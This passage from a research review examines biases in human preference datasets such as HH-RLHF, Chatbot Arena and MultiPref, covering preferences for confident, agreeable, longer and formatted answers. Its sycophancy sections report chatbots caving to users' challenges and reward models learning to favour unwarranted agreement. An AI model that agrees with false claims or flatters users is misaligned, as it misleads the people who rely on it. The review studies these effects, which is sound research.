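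Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may dominate the choice there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The features they found do not seem to depend much on technical choices. Repeating the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model, or with a different random starting point, produced similar features. The features also resemble the reasons raters give. In Community Alignment, 60% of the annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the features active in the response pair being explained, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

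The table shows the features most closely related to confidence from Movva and colleagues' full lists. It includes PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and harmful answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
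| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |

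Raters from several separate pools therefore favoured the more definite answer, even with length held equal. Community Alignment shows almost no effect, one PRISM feature shows the opposite preference, and PKU-SafeRLHF has a separate feature for hedging and tentative language with an effect of +3. Small effects deserve little weight, since only 12 of the 25 Reddit features and 7 of the 16 PKU-SafeRLHF features passed the researchers' significance test.

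PRISM is only a partial exception. Its raters marked down definitive opinions, but they also marked down expressions of uncertainty in place of an answer, and answers that declined to take any position on a controversial topic lost 14 points. PRISM's organisers had encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. On these subjects, raters seem to have wanted substantive answers that did not take sides, rather than hesitant ones. This may also be why the more confident answer still won 61% of the time in the analysis by Findeis and colleagues, since an answer can confidently explain the arguments over abortion law without declaring which side is right.

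Because each dataset has its own list of features, a difference between two lists may come from the wording of the descriptions. To compare datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general traits and had one AI judge label 10,000 pairs per dataset for each. Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting predicted raters' choices fairly consistently. Many other traits did not:

- Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on Reddit and in Arena but lowered them in HH-RLHF.
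- An informal tone helped in Arena, while PRISM's largest effect was a dislike of it.
- Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences, and Community Alignment's annotators disliked it. A critical stance is close to the opposite of flattery, so this is another sign that agreeable answers do not have the same appeal everywhere.

The datasets differed most on refusals. Refusing a request had the largest negative effect in Arena, at 31 points, and the researchers found that the rejected answers had often correctly refused a toxic request. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests had a negative effect of 14 points instead. Because these opposite results show that the method can detect disagreement between datasets, the similar results for hedging are more informative about confident tone than they would be if every trait had come out the same.

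The 32 features explain some datasets better than others. Predictions based on them achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing in Arena, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss much of what guided HH-RLHF's raters, perhaps including finer differences in tone.

### Would raters choose the confident answer anyway?

Confident answers may win because they are more often right. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models exam questions, answers containing a strengthener were correct 53% of the time, and answers containing a weakener 32% of the time. Raters who cared only about correctness would choose the correct answer when only one of the two was correct, and otherwise toss a coin. If the confident and hedged answers in a preference dataset had these accuracies, such raters would choose the confident one 60.5% of the time (50% plus half of the 21-point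 difference in accuracy), even with no bias toward tone. This is almost the rate observed in Arena and PRISM.

Correctness probably explains less than this in practice. Raters often cannot tell which answer is right, many prompts ask for advice or opinions, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2023. But a win rate of 61% does not establish a bias on its own. An analyst could try to hold correctness equal, as Movva and colleagues did with length, but would need reliable correctness labels. On a small sample of Arena pairs, Findeis and colleagues' AI judge matched human labels only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually correct.

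Movva and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing questions with objective answers. Definitive answers still gained 8 points on Reddit, equivalent to a 54% win rate. Findeis and colleagues found much higher win rates for confidence, 61% to 64%, without controlling for length, but the datasets and definitions also differ. Even on questions with no single right answer, some advice is better, and people who know a subject well may write more definitively.

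Relevance is another possible explanation. In Community Alignment, answers lost 34 points for emphasising environmental sustainability. Movva and colleagues looked at the answers and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, received advice on renting clothes and buying second-hand. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or left of politics. Hedges may also lose because they are irrelevant, when they take up space with qualifications that the user had no use for.

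Hedging also overlaps with failing to answer. The HH-RLHF feature that lost 14 points combines uncertainty with deflection, and its closest match in the repeat analysis describes answers that express confusion or lack of knowledge instead of giving a substantive answer. "I don't know" and "probably Tuesday, but check the website" both express uncertainty, but only the second helps the person asking much. Figures from Findeis and colleagues fit this explanation, since the datasets where refusals won less often were also those where admitted uncertainty won less often. Answers that refused won 12% of the time in Arena, 34% in PRISM and 59% in MultiPref, while answers that admitted uncertainty won 41%, 48% and 53% respectively. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but some of the apparent penalty for hedging may be a penalty for failing to answer.

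Whatever the cause, the labels can mislead a reward model. HH-RLHF's raters may reasonably have preferred a useful answer to an evasive one, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on their choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even where it is warranted.

Confidence is also hard to measure because people and AI judges do not always agree on what sounds confident. In the check on Arena, two researchers from Findeis's team labelled 101 pairs without seeing the AI judge's choices. Where both saw a difference in confidence, they picked the same answer only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. The AI judge matched their combined labels 84% of the time on confidence and 95% on verbosity. If the judge's errors are random, they make raters' preference for confidence look weaker than it is. If it tends to label well-organised or correct answers as confident,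 the preference will look stronger. Because the same AI judge labelled all three datasets, this tendency would affect all of them, which could help explain why the results for confidence are so similar.

Changing the AI judge can reverse a result. Findeis and colleagues had two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, compare ten chatbots with an older model, GPT-4o, on 500 prompts. Gemini rated GPT-5.1-Chat less confident than GPT-4o (a strength of −0.12), while Claude rated it much more confident (0.44). Both rated it less verbose, with a strength of −0.85. Claude also rated GPT-5.1-Chat much more likely to state conclusions without full reasoning, so Claude, unlike Gemini, may have mistaken bluntness for confidence.

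A smaller test by Findeis and colleagues examined raters' choices rather than chatbots. It used 1,000 MultiPref pairs, only the experts' choices, and GPT-4o-mini as the AI judge. The strength of confident statements was 0.21, compared with 0.06 for the full dataset with Gemini. Using only experts' choices is unlikely to explain the increase, since experts generally showed weaker preferences than MultiPref's other raters. GPT-4o-mini may have labelled one answer as more confident in more pairs, which would raise the strength without changing how often the confident answer won. Both judges' labels indicate that MultiPref's raters favoured confident answers, but the estimates of how much this matters across the dataset differ more than threefold.

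## Agreement with the user in preference labels

A preference for agreement is harder to interpret than a preference for length, because agreeing with the user is often correct. Findeis and colleagues found opposite results in Chatbot Arena and MultiPref when they looked only at users who were wrong, but each result was based on just a few hundred pairs.

### Matching the user's beliefs in HH-RLHF

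Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The team first found that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta often gave in to users. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. Because all five had learned from human feedback, the team then looked for a cause in the preference labels.

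They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or more assertive. They then fitted a regression to the raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows the feature more, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature matters when the other features are equal. The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each α was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, then revised that assumption using the data.

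The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%. The features that Movva and colleagues' software found explained much less of the variation in HH-RLHF choices, perhaps because they did not include broad judgments such as truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. It remained among the best predictors when they varied the analysis, though it did not always rank first. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised an answer's probability of being chosen from 50% to about 56%.

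The ranking may slightly overstate the effect of agreement. GPT-4 had answered two questions about agreement, one on views the user had stated and one on views the user had implied. The regression could not reliably separate the effects of the two, so the researchers reported them combined, whereas each of the other features was measured with a single question.

A bigger problem is that both questions covered preferences as well as beliefs. If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, choosing the answer without meat because it matches their preferences is not a bias. The regression controls for truthfulness, at least as GPT-4 judged it, but doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. It therefore shows that HH-RLHF's raters favoured answers that fitted the user's views, but not how often they should have chosen differently. Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly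 in a separate experiment by asking crowdworkers to choose between corrections of a false belief and persuasive agreement with it.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably one cause of sycophancy, and later papers often treated them as the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that idea by running three sycophancy tests on each of three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

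Even so, the chosen answers in all three models' preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on a measure of sycophancy based on the model's internal activity. The labels therefore did favour agreement, but most of the sycophantic behaviour was present before preference training. Some of it may still come indirectly from preference labels, because other chatbots that had been trained on preferences wrote many of the demonstrations used in the earlier stage.

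### Sympathy and doubtful premises in personal advice

People who ask for advice about their lives often make no factual claim that an answer could confirm or correct. For these cases, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to keep up in front of others. An answer can protect the user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might challenge it. The researchers looked for four behaviours in preference data:

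- Emotional validation: reassuring the user and expressing empathy without criticism.
- Indirect language: hedging, or suggesting rather than telling.
- Indirect action: recommending ways to cope, such as taking a deep breath, rather than steps that would change the situation.
- Accepting the framing: taking over the user's assumptions even when they are questionable.

One user in the advice data had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and wanted to become more fearless. Tips for overcoming fear would accept the user's framing. A human adviser challenged it by replying that fear is a valuable friend.

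GPT-4o labelled the answers to 1,404 requests for advice: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS (the organisation behind Chatbot Arena) and 99 from UltraFeedback. Chosen answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. The study found no difference in indirect action or in accepting the request's framing.

The analysis pools all the requests, so it cannot show whether separate groups of raters agree. Two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM, which makes the result mostly evidence about PRISM's participants. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, supplied only 7% and probably had little influence.

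*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same paper, adds 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF as a separate comparison. It measures three of the behaviours in these pairs and in 1,445 requests for advice from the original three sources. The table shows how often chosen and rejected answers displayed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Advice requests, chosen | Advice requests, rejected | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
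|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant in both comparisons but no larger than 6 points. Validation was so rare in HH-RLHF that it can have decided very few choices. Accepting a doubtful premise, the behaviour closest to sycophancy in the strict sense, made no measurable difference here. Raters seem to have liked sympathetic, tactful wording without favouring answers that left the user's assumptions unchallenged.

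An indirect answer such as "you could try talking to her about it" still gives the user something to act on, so the result for indirectness need not conflict with the dislike of uncertainty and deflection among HH-RLHF's raters. Length may also have affected the results, since a longer answer has more room for sympathy and suggestions, and Cheng and colleagues compared the rates without controlling for length.

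### Deciding whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to assess the user's claims before assessing the answers. The judge gave each claim one of seven labels.

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun" |
| Partially valid | Some truth, but missing something important, such as "cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet" |
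| Invalid | Contradicted by the evidence, such as "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" |
| Unsupported | Testable, but without good evidence, such as "turmeric cures arthritis" |
| Contested | Evidence and experts on both sides, such as "remote work is more productive" |
| Religious or value-based | A matter of faith or moral outlook that evidence cannot settle |
| Unverifiable | The user's own experience, such as "my boss yelled at me today" |

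The judge also estimates how open the user is to disagreement and how much harm agreeing would cause if the user were wrong. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). The steps in between are softer challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, leaving out a relevant concern, and implicit validation.

This produces an agreeableness score, which is the answer's position on the scale, whether or not agreement is appropriate. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement, which marks answers that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. A different flag, for inappropriate pushback, marks answers that strongly challenge a valid claim.

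Three of the researchers checked the inappropriate-agreement flag on 299 answers. They labelled the answers independently, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The AI judge matched the majority on 275 answers (92%). In all 24 mismatches, it flagged an answer that most of the researchers considered acceptable, so its flags probably make inappropriate agreement look more common than it is. In another check, it matched experts on 92 of 99 examples that had not appeared in its instructions.

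The main results depend on the judge correctly ranking two answers by agreeableness, but neither check tested this. When the judge made mistakes on the 99 examples, it often confused neighbouring steps on the scale, such as implicit and explicit validation. A one-step mistake can turn a tie into a win for either answer.

### The agreement gap in three datasets

The team sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Community Alignment's annotators chose one answer out of four, so each of its 10,964 choices became about three pairs, with the chosen answer paired with each of the others.

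The agreement gap is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The last column of the table gives the more agreeable answer's win rate, excluding ties. In HH-RLHF, for example, this is 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9), or 59%.

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen answer more agreeable | Tie | Chosen answer less agreeable | Agreement gap (points) | Win rate without ties |
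|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Excluding ties, where both responses are equally agreeable, Anthropic's crowdworkers in HH-RLHF and Arena's volunteers chose the more agreeable response at almost the same rate. HH-RLHF has the larger gap only because more of its pairs differ in agreeableness. Community Alignment has more ties, and its raters chose the more agreeable response less often when the pair differed.

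Two other AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded part of the same data. All the gaps stayed positive, ranging across the three judges from 7 to 11 points in HH-RLHF and Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 points in Community Alignment.

The judges agreed much less about individual pairs. Any two of them reached the same verdict (A more agreeable, B more agreeable or a tie) on only 54% to 61% of pairs from HH-RLHF or Arena. If the errors behind these disagreements are random, the true gaps are larger than the measured ones. This comparison would not reveal a mistake that all three judges share.

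### When agreement is unwarranted

If raters simply liked being agreed with, the agreement gap should be about as large when the user is wrong as when the user is right. The table shows the gap in percentage points, split by the claim's validity and subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues left out groups with 100 or fewer comparisons.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
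| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

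All three groups of raters preferred more agreeable answers when the user had made a valid claim, and much of this preference is good judgment. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured agreement more strongly than in any other row, while raters in the other two datasets showed little preference either way.

The Arena result is worrying, but the exact numbers in this row are imprecise. In a group of just over 100 comparisons, chance alone can move the gap by more than ten points in either direction. A gap of +23.4 is larger than chance would likely produce, but gaps of +3.4 and −2.3 could come from raters with no preference.

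The flags for inappropriate behaviour cover far more pairs. Chosen answers were slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF (+2.3 points) and Arena (+2.0), and about equally likely in Community Alignment (+0.1). They were less likely to contain inappropriate pushback in all three datasets, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF, 4.1 in Arena and 0.7 in Community Alignment.

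When only one of two answers in Arena agreed inappropriately, it won about 55% of the time. When only one wrongly challenged a valid claim, it won 26% of the time. In HH-RLHF, these rates were 58% and 41%. Arena voters were therefore much better at rejecting unwarranted criticism than unwarranted agreement. This is expected when people judge answers to their own messages, since they may recognize a mistaken criticism more easily than their own mistakes.

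Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains many valid user claims, raters will often have good reasons to choose agreement, but a reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general. Training can then amplify even a small preference for agreement. They suggest checking how often users are right in a dataset and reweighting it so that agreement isn't preferred mainly in cases where the user should be corrected.

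### Defensive users and high stakes

When users made valid claims, the gaps were also larger if the users seemed closed to disagreement (+19.3 in HH-RLHF, +21.8 in Arena and +8.6 in Community Alignment) than if they invited criticism (+13.9, +13.4 and +3.2, respectively).

When a user was wrong but open to correction, Arena voters slightly favored the less agreeable answer (−3.5), while annotators for HH-RLHF (+6.7) and Community Alignment (+4.1) favored the more agreeable one. The order was reversed for invalid moral claims, where Arena voters favored agreement more than Community Alignment's annotators did, so neither group treats agreement with false claims the same way in every case.

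Higher stakes had opposite effects on the agreement gap in the two older datasets. In Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, where a wrong endorsement could do the most harm. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The gap barely changed in Community Alignment, from 1.0 to 1.8.

Refusals may explain part of this difference. Claims about dangerous plans count as high-stakes, and the less agreeable answer to them will often be a warning or a refusal. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters disliked answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests. If refusals do play a part, the difference reflects what each group thought a chatbot should help with as much as how it felt about being contradicted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

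### Why Community Alignment looks different

The small gap in Community Alignment could mean that a different group of people, given different instructions, does not share the bias. If so, a developer might be able to avoid it by changing vendor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that representative groups of annotators and more diverse sampling could produce labels that discourage unwarranted agreement.

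Another possible explanation is how the answers were generated. Arena usually pairs answers from different models, whereas most of Community Alignment's came from a single model and varied mainly in topic and content. If four answers all accept what the user said and then recommend different things, the annotator's choice can't reveal a preference for agreement.

The 70% tie rate fits this explanation, but ties alone would not make the gap so small. If Community Alignment's annotators had favoured the more agreeable answer as often as the other raters did, in 59% of the pairs that differed, the gap would have been about 5 points with the same number of ties, but it was 1.5. By this estimate, ties account for roughly half of the difference between Community Alignment and Arena, and the lower win rate accounts for the rest.

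That lower win rate isn't reliable evidence about the raters either, because the calculation counts a difference of one step on the scale the same as a difference of six. If Community Alignment's answers differ by smaller amounts, even raters who strongly prefer agreement would choose the more agreeable answer only a little more than half the time. An AI judge is also most likely to make mistakes when the differences are small.

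The labels from the other two AI judges support different explanations for the smaller gap in Community Alignment. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 72% of the pairs as ties, but in the rest the more agreeable answer won 56% of the time, close to its 59% for HH-RLHF. On its labels, ties explain most of the smaller gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled only 55% of the pairs as ties, close to its 52% for Arena, yet the more agreeable answer won just 52% of the rest. On its labels, the raters did behave differently. The two judges graded different subsets of the data, so some of the disagreement may come from the examples rather than the judges.

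HH-RLHF's replies came from one company's models, yet it had the fewest ties of the three datasets, which suggests that related models don't always produce equally agreeable answers. Ties depend on how much the answers vary, and Community Alignment's answers were written to vary in values rather than in willingness to contradict the user.

Subject matter and language explain less. Community Alignment users talked about their own character in 37% of examples, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Arena, and they made fewer factual claims. But even for valid factual claims alone, the gap was only 4 points in Community Alignment, compared with about 14 in the other two datasets. In Community Alignment's English examples, the overall gap was just 0.7 points.

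American annotators did not consistently resist agreement either. They favoured the more agreeable answer by 10 points when the user was wrong about a fact, but the less agreeable one by 14 points when the user made a contested claim about their own character. These figures come from 375 and 267 pairs respectively, but each choice an annotator made supplies three pairs, so the figures are less precise than the pair counts suggest. Having Community Alignment's annotators judge pairs from Arena, with the instructions unchanged, would show how much of the small gap comes from the answers.

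## Crowd votes, user ratings and paid annotators compared

Volunteers and paid raters both lean towards longer answers, though by different amounts. They also rate for different reasons. A visitor to a voting website may be curious about the models, a ChatGPT user may click a thumbs-up while doing something else, and a paid annotator is doing a job.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Counting how often the longer answer wins on Chatbot Arena would be a misleading measure of voters' bias toward length, because better models may also write longer answers. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a method intended to separate a model's strength from the style of its answers.

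Arena's ordinary ranking gives each model a Bradley-Terry score based on its wins and losses. Style control adds four terms to the same regression, one for the difference between the two answers in length and one each for their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

P(A chosen) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models, each z is a difference in style, and each γ measures how much that difference matters to voters. The regression estimates the β and γ values together. If a model wins partly because it writes long answers, the length term accounts for that part of its success and the model's score falls.

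The length difference is proportional to the total length of the two answers:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Suppose one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500. Few readers would notice the 20-token difference, and the formula divides it by the combined length to give 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, the difference is still 20 tokens, but the formula gives 20/60, or about 0.33, which is 17 times as large. LMSYS then normalised each style difference so that the four coefficients would be comparable.

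Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature was normalised in the usual way, by dividing by its standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time when the models were equally strong. An answer one standard deviation higher on lists would win about 51% of the time.

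Leaving length out of the regression raises the coefficient for lists to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Leaving out formatting has much less effect on the length coefficient, which rises only to 0.267. So most of the apparent preference for lists seems to be a preference for longer answers, while little of the length preference comes from formatting.

The adjustment changed some rankings considerably. The table shows where six models ranked before and after each version of it.

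| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking but ended up to 14 places apart after controlling for style. The top model stayed first throughout, so style wasn't the only thing voters rewarded. Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's rank also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' answers, and Claude 3 Opus may have used unusually little formatting.

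Style control gives each model its own score, so the length coefficient cannot simply reflect stronger models writing longer answers on average. But a single model's longer answers may also be better than its shorter ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Style control would attribute some of that improvement to style. It therefore gives better evidence of a length preference than a raw count does, but it does not show how much of that preference is bias.

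### Cheerful answers and emojis

By April 2025, newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* to test whether this expressiveness helped the newer models. They counted emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI model, sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

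The table gives the coefficients from two regressions, one that also controlled for length and formatting and one that did not.

| Feature | Controlling for length and formatting | Not controlling for them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
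| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but the coefficient for length in the first regression was 0.238, about eight times the coefficient for a very positive tone and barely changed from the 2024 analysis. Emojis had almost no effect of their own. Answers full of emojis may do well because they are enthusiastic, but adding emojis without changing the tone would probably not help.

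The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so some of the advantage may come from newer models being both better and more cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that users sometimes asked for negative answers, for instance by telling the chatbot to "roast" them.

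Tone is separate from agreement, since a chatbot can correct a mistake warmly or confirm it drily. The tone classifier was instructed to ignore what the user had written, so the results show that voters liked encouragement, but not whether they liked it when they were wrong. The regression also has no term for confident wording, so it can't show whether voters preferred it.

### What the leaderboard uses now

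The voting site has since separated from LMSYS and become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, extended for style control. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but lists no separate ranking with sentiment control. LMArena has published the code for the style-controlled rankings in *Arena-Rank*.

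According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, without style control, the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This change implies that style control was already the default for chat. Arena did not publish the size of the difference or say which stylistic traits caused it.

The preferences seem to have lasted for text. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients "fairly stable" in votes from April to July 2025, even though the site introduced a new interface in May and the share of coding prompts rose. A length preference that persists through such changes is unlikely to come from one batch of models or one version of the interface, but it could still come from the kind of people who visit Arena.

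### A second crowd on SEAL Showdown

In September 2025, Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data, launched a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company collects votes inside a chat app. Users talk to whichever model they like, and the app occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing either answer. One answer comes from the model they were using and the other from a different model, with both names hidden. Users choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues.

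| | Chatbot Arena | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Anyone who visits the site | Verified contributors to Scale, with one account each |
| Which answers they compare | Two models chosen by the site | The user's current model and a rival |
| Coding prompts | 26% | 12% |
| English prompts | Slightly more than half | 65% |
| Length difference in the regression | Relative to the total length of both answers | Number of tokens |

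The prompt figures come from different classifiers, so they are only roughly comparable. The Arena column covers votes from spring and summer 2025.

Showdown's users strongly favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. These percentages don't add up to 100 because users could also declare a tie. Assuming an answer's position on the screen made no difference, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the rest.

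Such pairs are extreme. Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, so one answer may have been a full essay and the other a summary, a refusal or a truncated answer. The win rates also aren't adjusted for the models' strength. They can't be compared directly with the 56% estimated from Arena's coefficient, which describes a typical difference in length.

The limit on length preference seems to vary between datasets. In PARIKSHA, a multilingual evaluation, longer answers lost some of their advantage once the difference in length was large, but on Showdown their win rate kept rising as the difference grew. This is probably because the extra text was better, since Showdown compared leading models, mostly in widely used languages.

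Scale AI also fitted a regression with terms for length, formatting and loading time, and found that users still favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. Controlling for length alone moved the wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Showdown and Arena both found that length affected the rankings, but they measured it differently. Showdown's regression treats a 20-token difference the same whether the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long or 500 and 520, so its length coefficient would not be comparable with Arena's.

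Some of the results depend on the display. Showdown's app shows Markdown as formatted headings, lists and bold text. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, which put it at a disadvantage, and it rose from ninth to fifth place when the regression controlled for formatting alone. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, although slower answers may have been better in ways the regression did not control for.

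The position of a comparison within a conversation can matter too. In March 2026, Arena began turning some of its ordinary chats into comparisons, much as Showdown does. Arena found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It added terms for both biases to its regression. Showdown's regression also has a term for whether an answer came from the model the user was already talking to.

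### Whether Showdown's voters are paid

Showdown's voters are not paid for voting, although Scale's main business is labelled data. They are contributors on Scale's Outlier platform, who get free access to leading models through the chat app and can skip any comparison or opt out altogether (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). Gu, a product manager at Scale, called participation "voluntary and unpaid" in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

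Sacra's investor research piece *Free user votes replace paid raters* contrasts Arena's unpaid voters with the contractors Scale pays to grade answers. Some Showdown contributors may also do paid labelling at other times, and they might bring habits from that work, such as rewarding thoroughness. But when they vote on Showdown, they are judging answers to their own questions.

Showdown is therefore a second crowd vote. Its results show that the length preference is not unique to Arena's visitors, prompts or interface, but they cannot show how pay affects that preference. Gu presents Showdown's users as more representative than the hobbyists on other leaderboards. They come from more than 100 countries, but 89% have a degree or are studying for one and their median age is 31, so they are hardly a cross-section of the public.

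About 95% of Showdown's votes came from users who each made fewer than 20 comparisons, so a few prolific voters with unusual tastes could not have produced its length preference. By contrast, a small group of workers produced most of the early HH-RLHF labels.

### Experts, crowdworkers and an AI on the same answers

MultiPref allows a cleaner comparison between raters because experts, crowdworkers and an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, all labelled the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues split the human labels into four sets, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, each covering all 10,000 pairs. They then measured how strongly each set favoured various traits. The table uses the same measure as their comparison between datasets.

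| The answer that… | Experts (two sets) | Crowdworkers (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

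Experts favoured verbose answers less than crowdworkers did. The more verbose answer won roughly 66% of the time with experts and 70% with crowdworkers or GPT-4 Turbo. The two sets of ratings from experts gave nearly identical results, as did the two from crowdworkers, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

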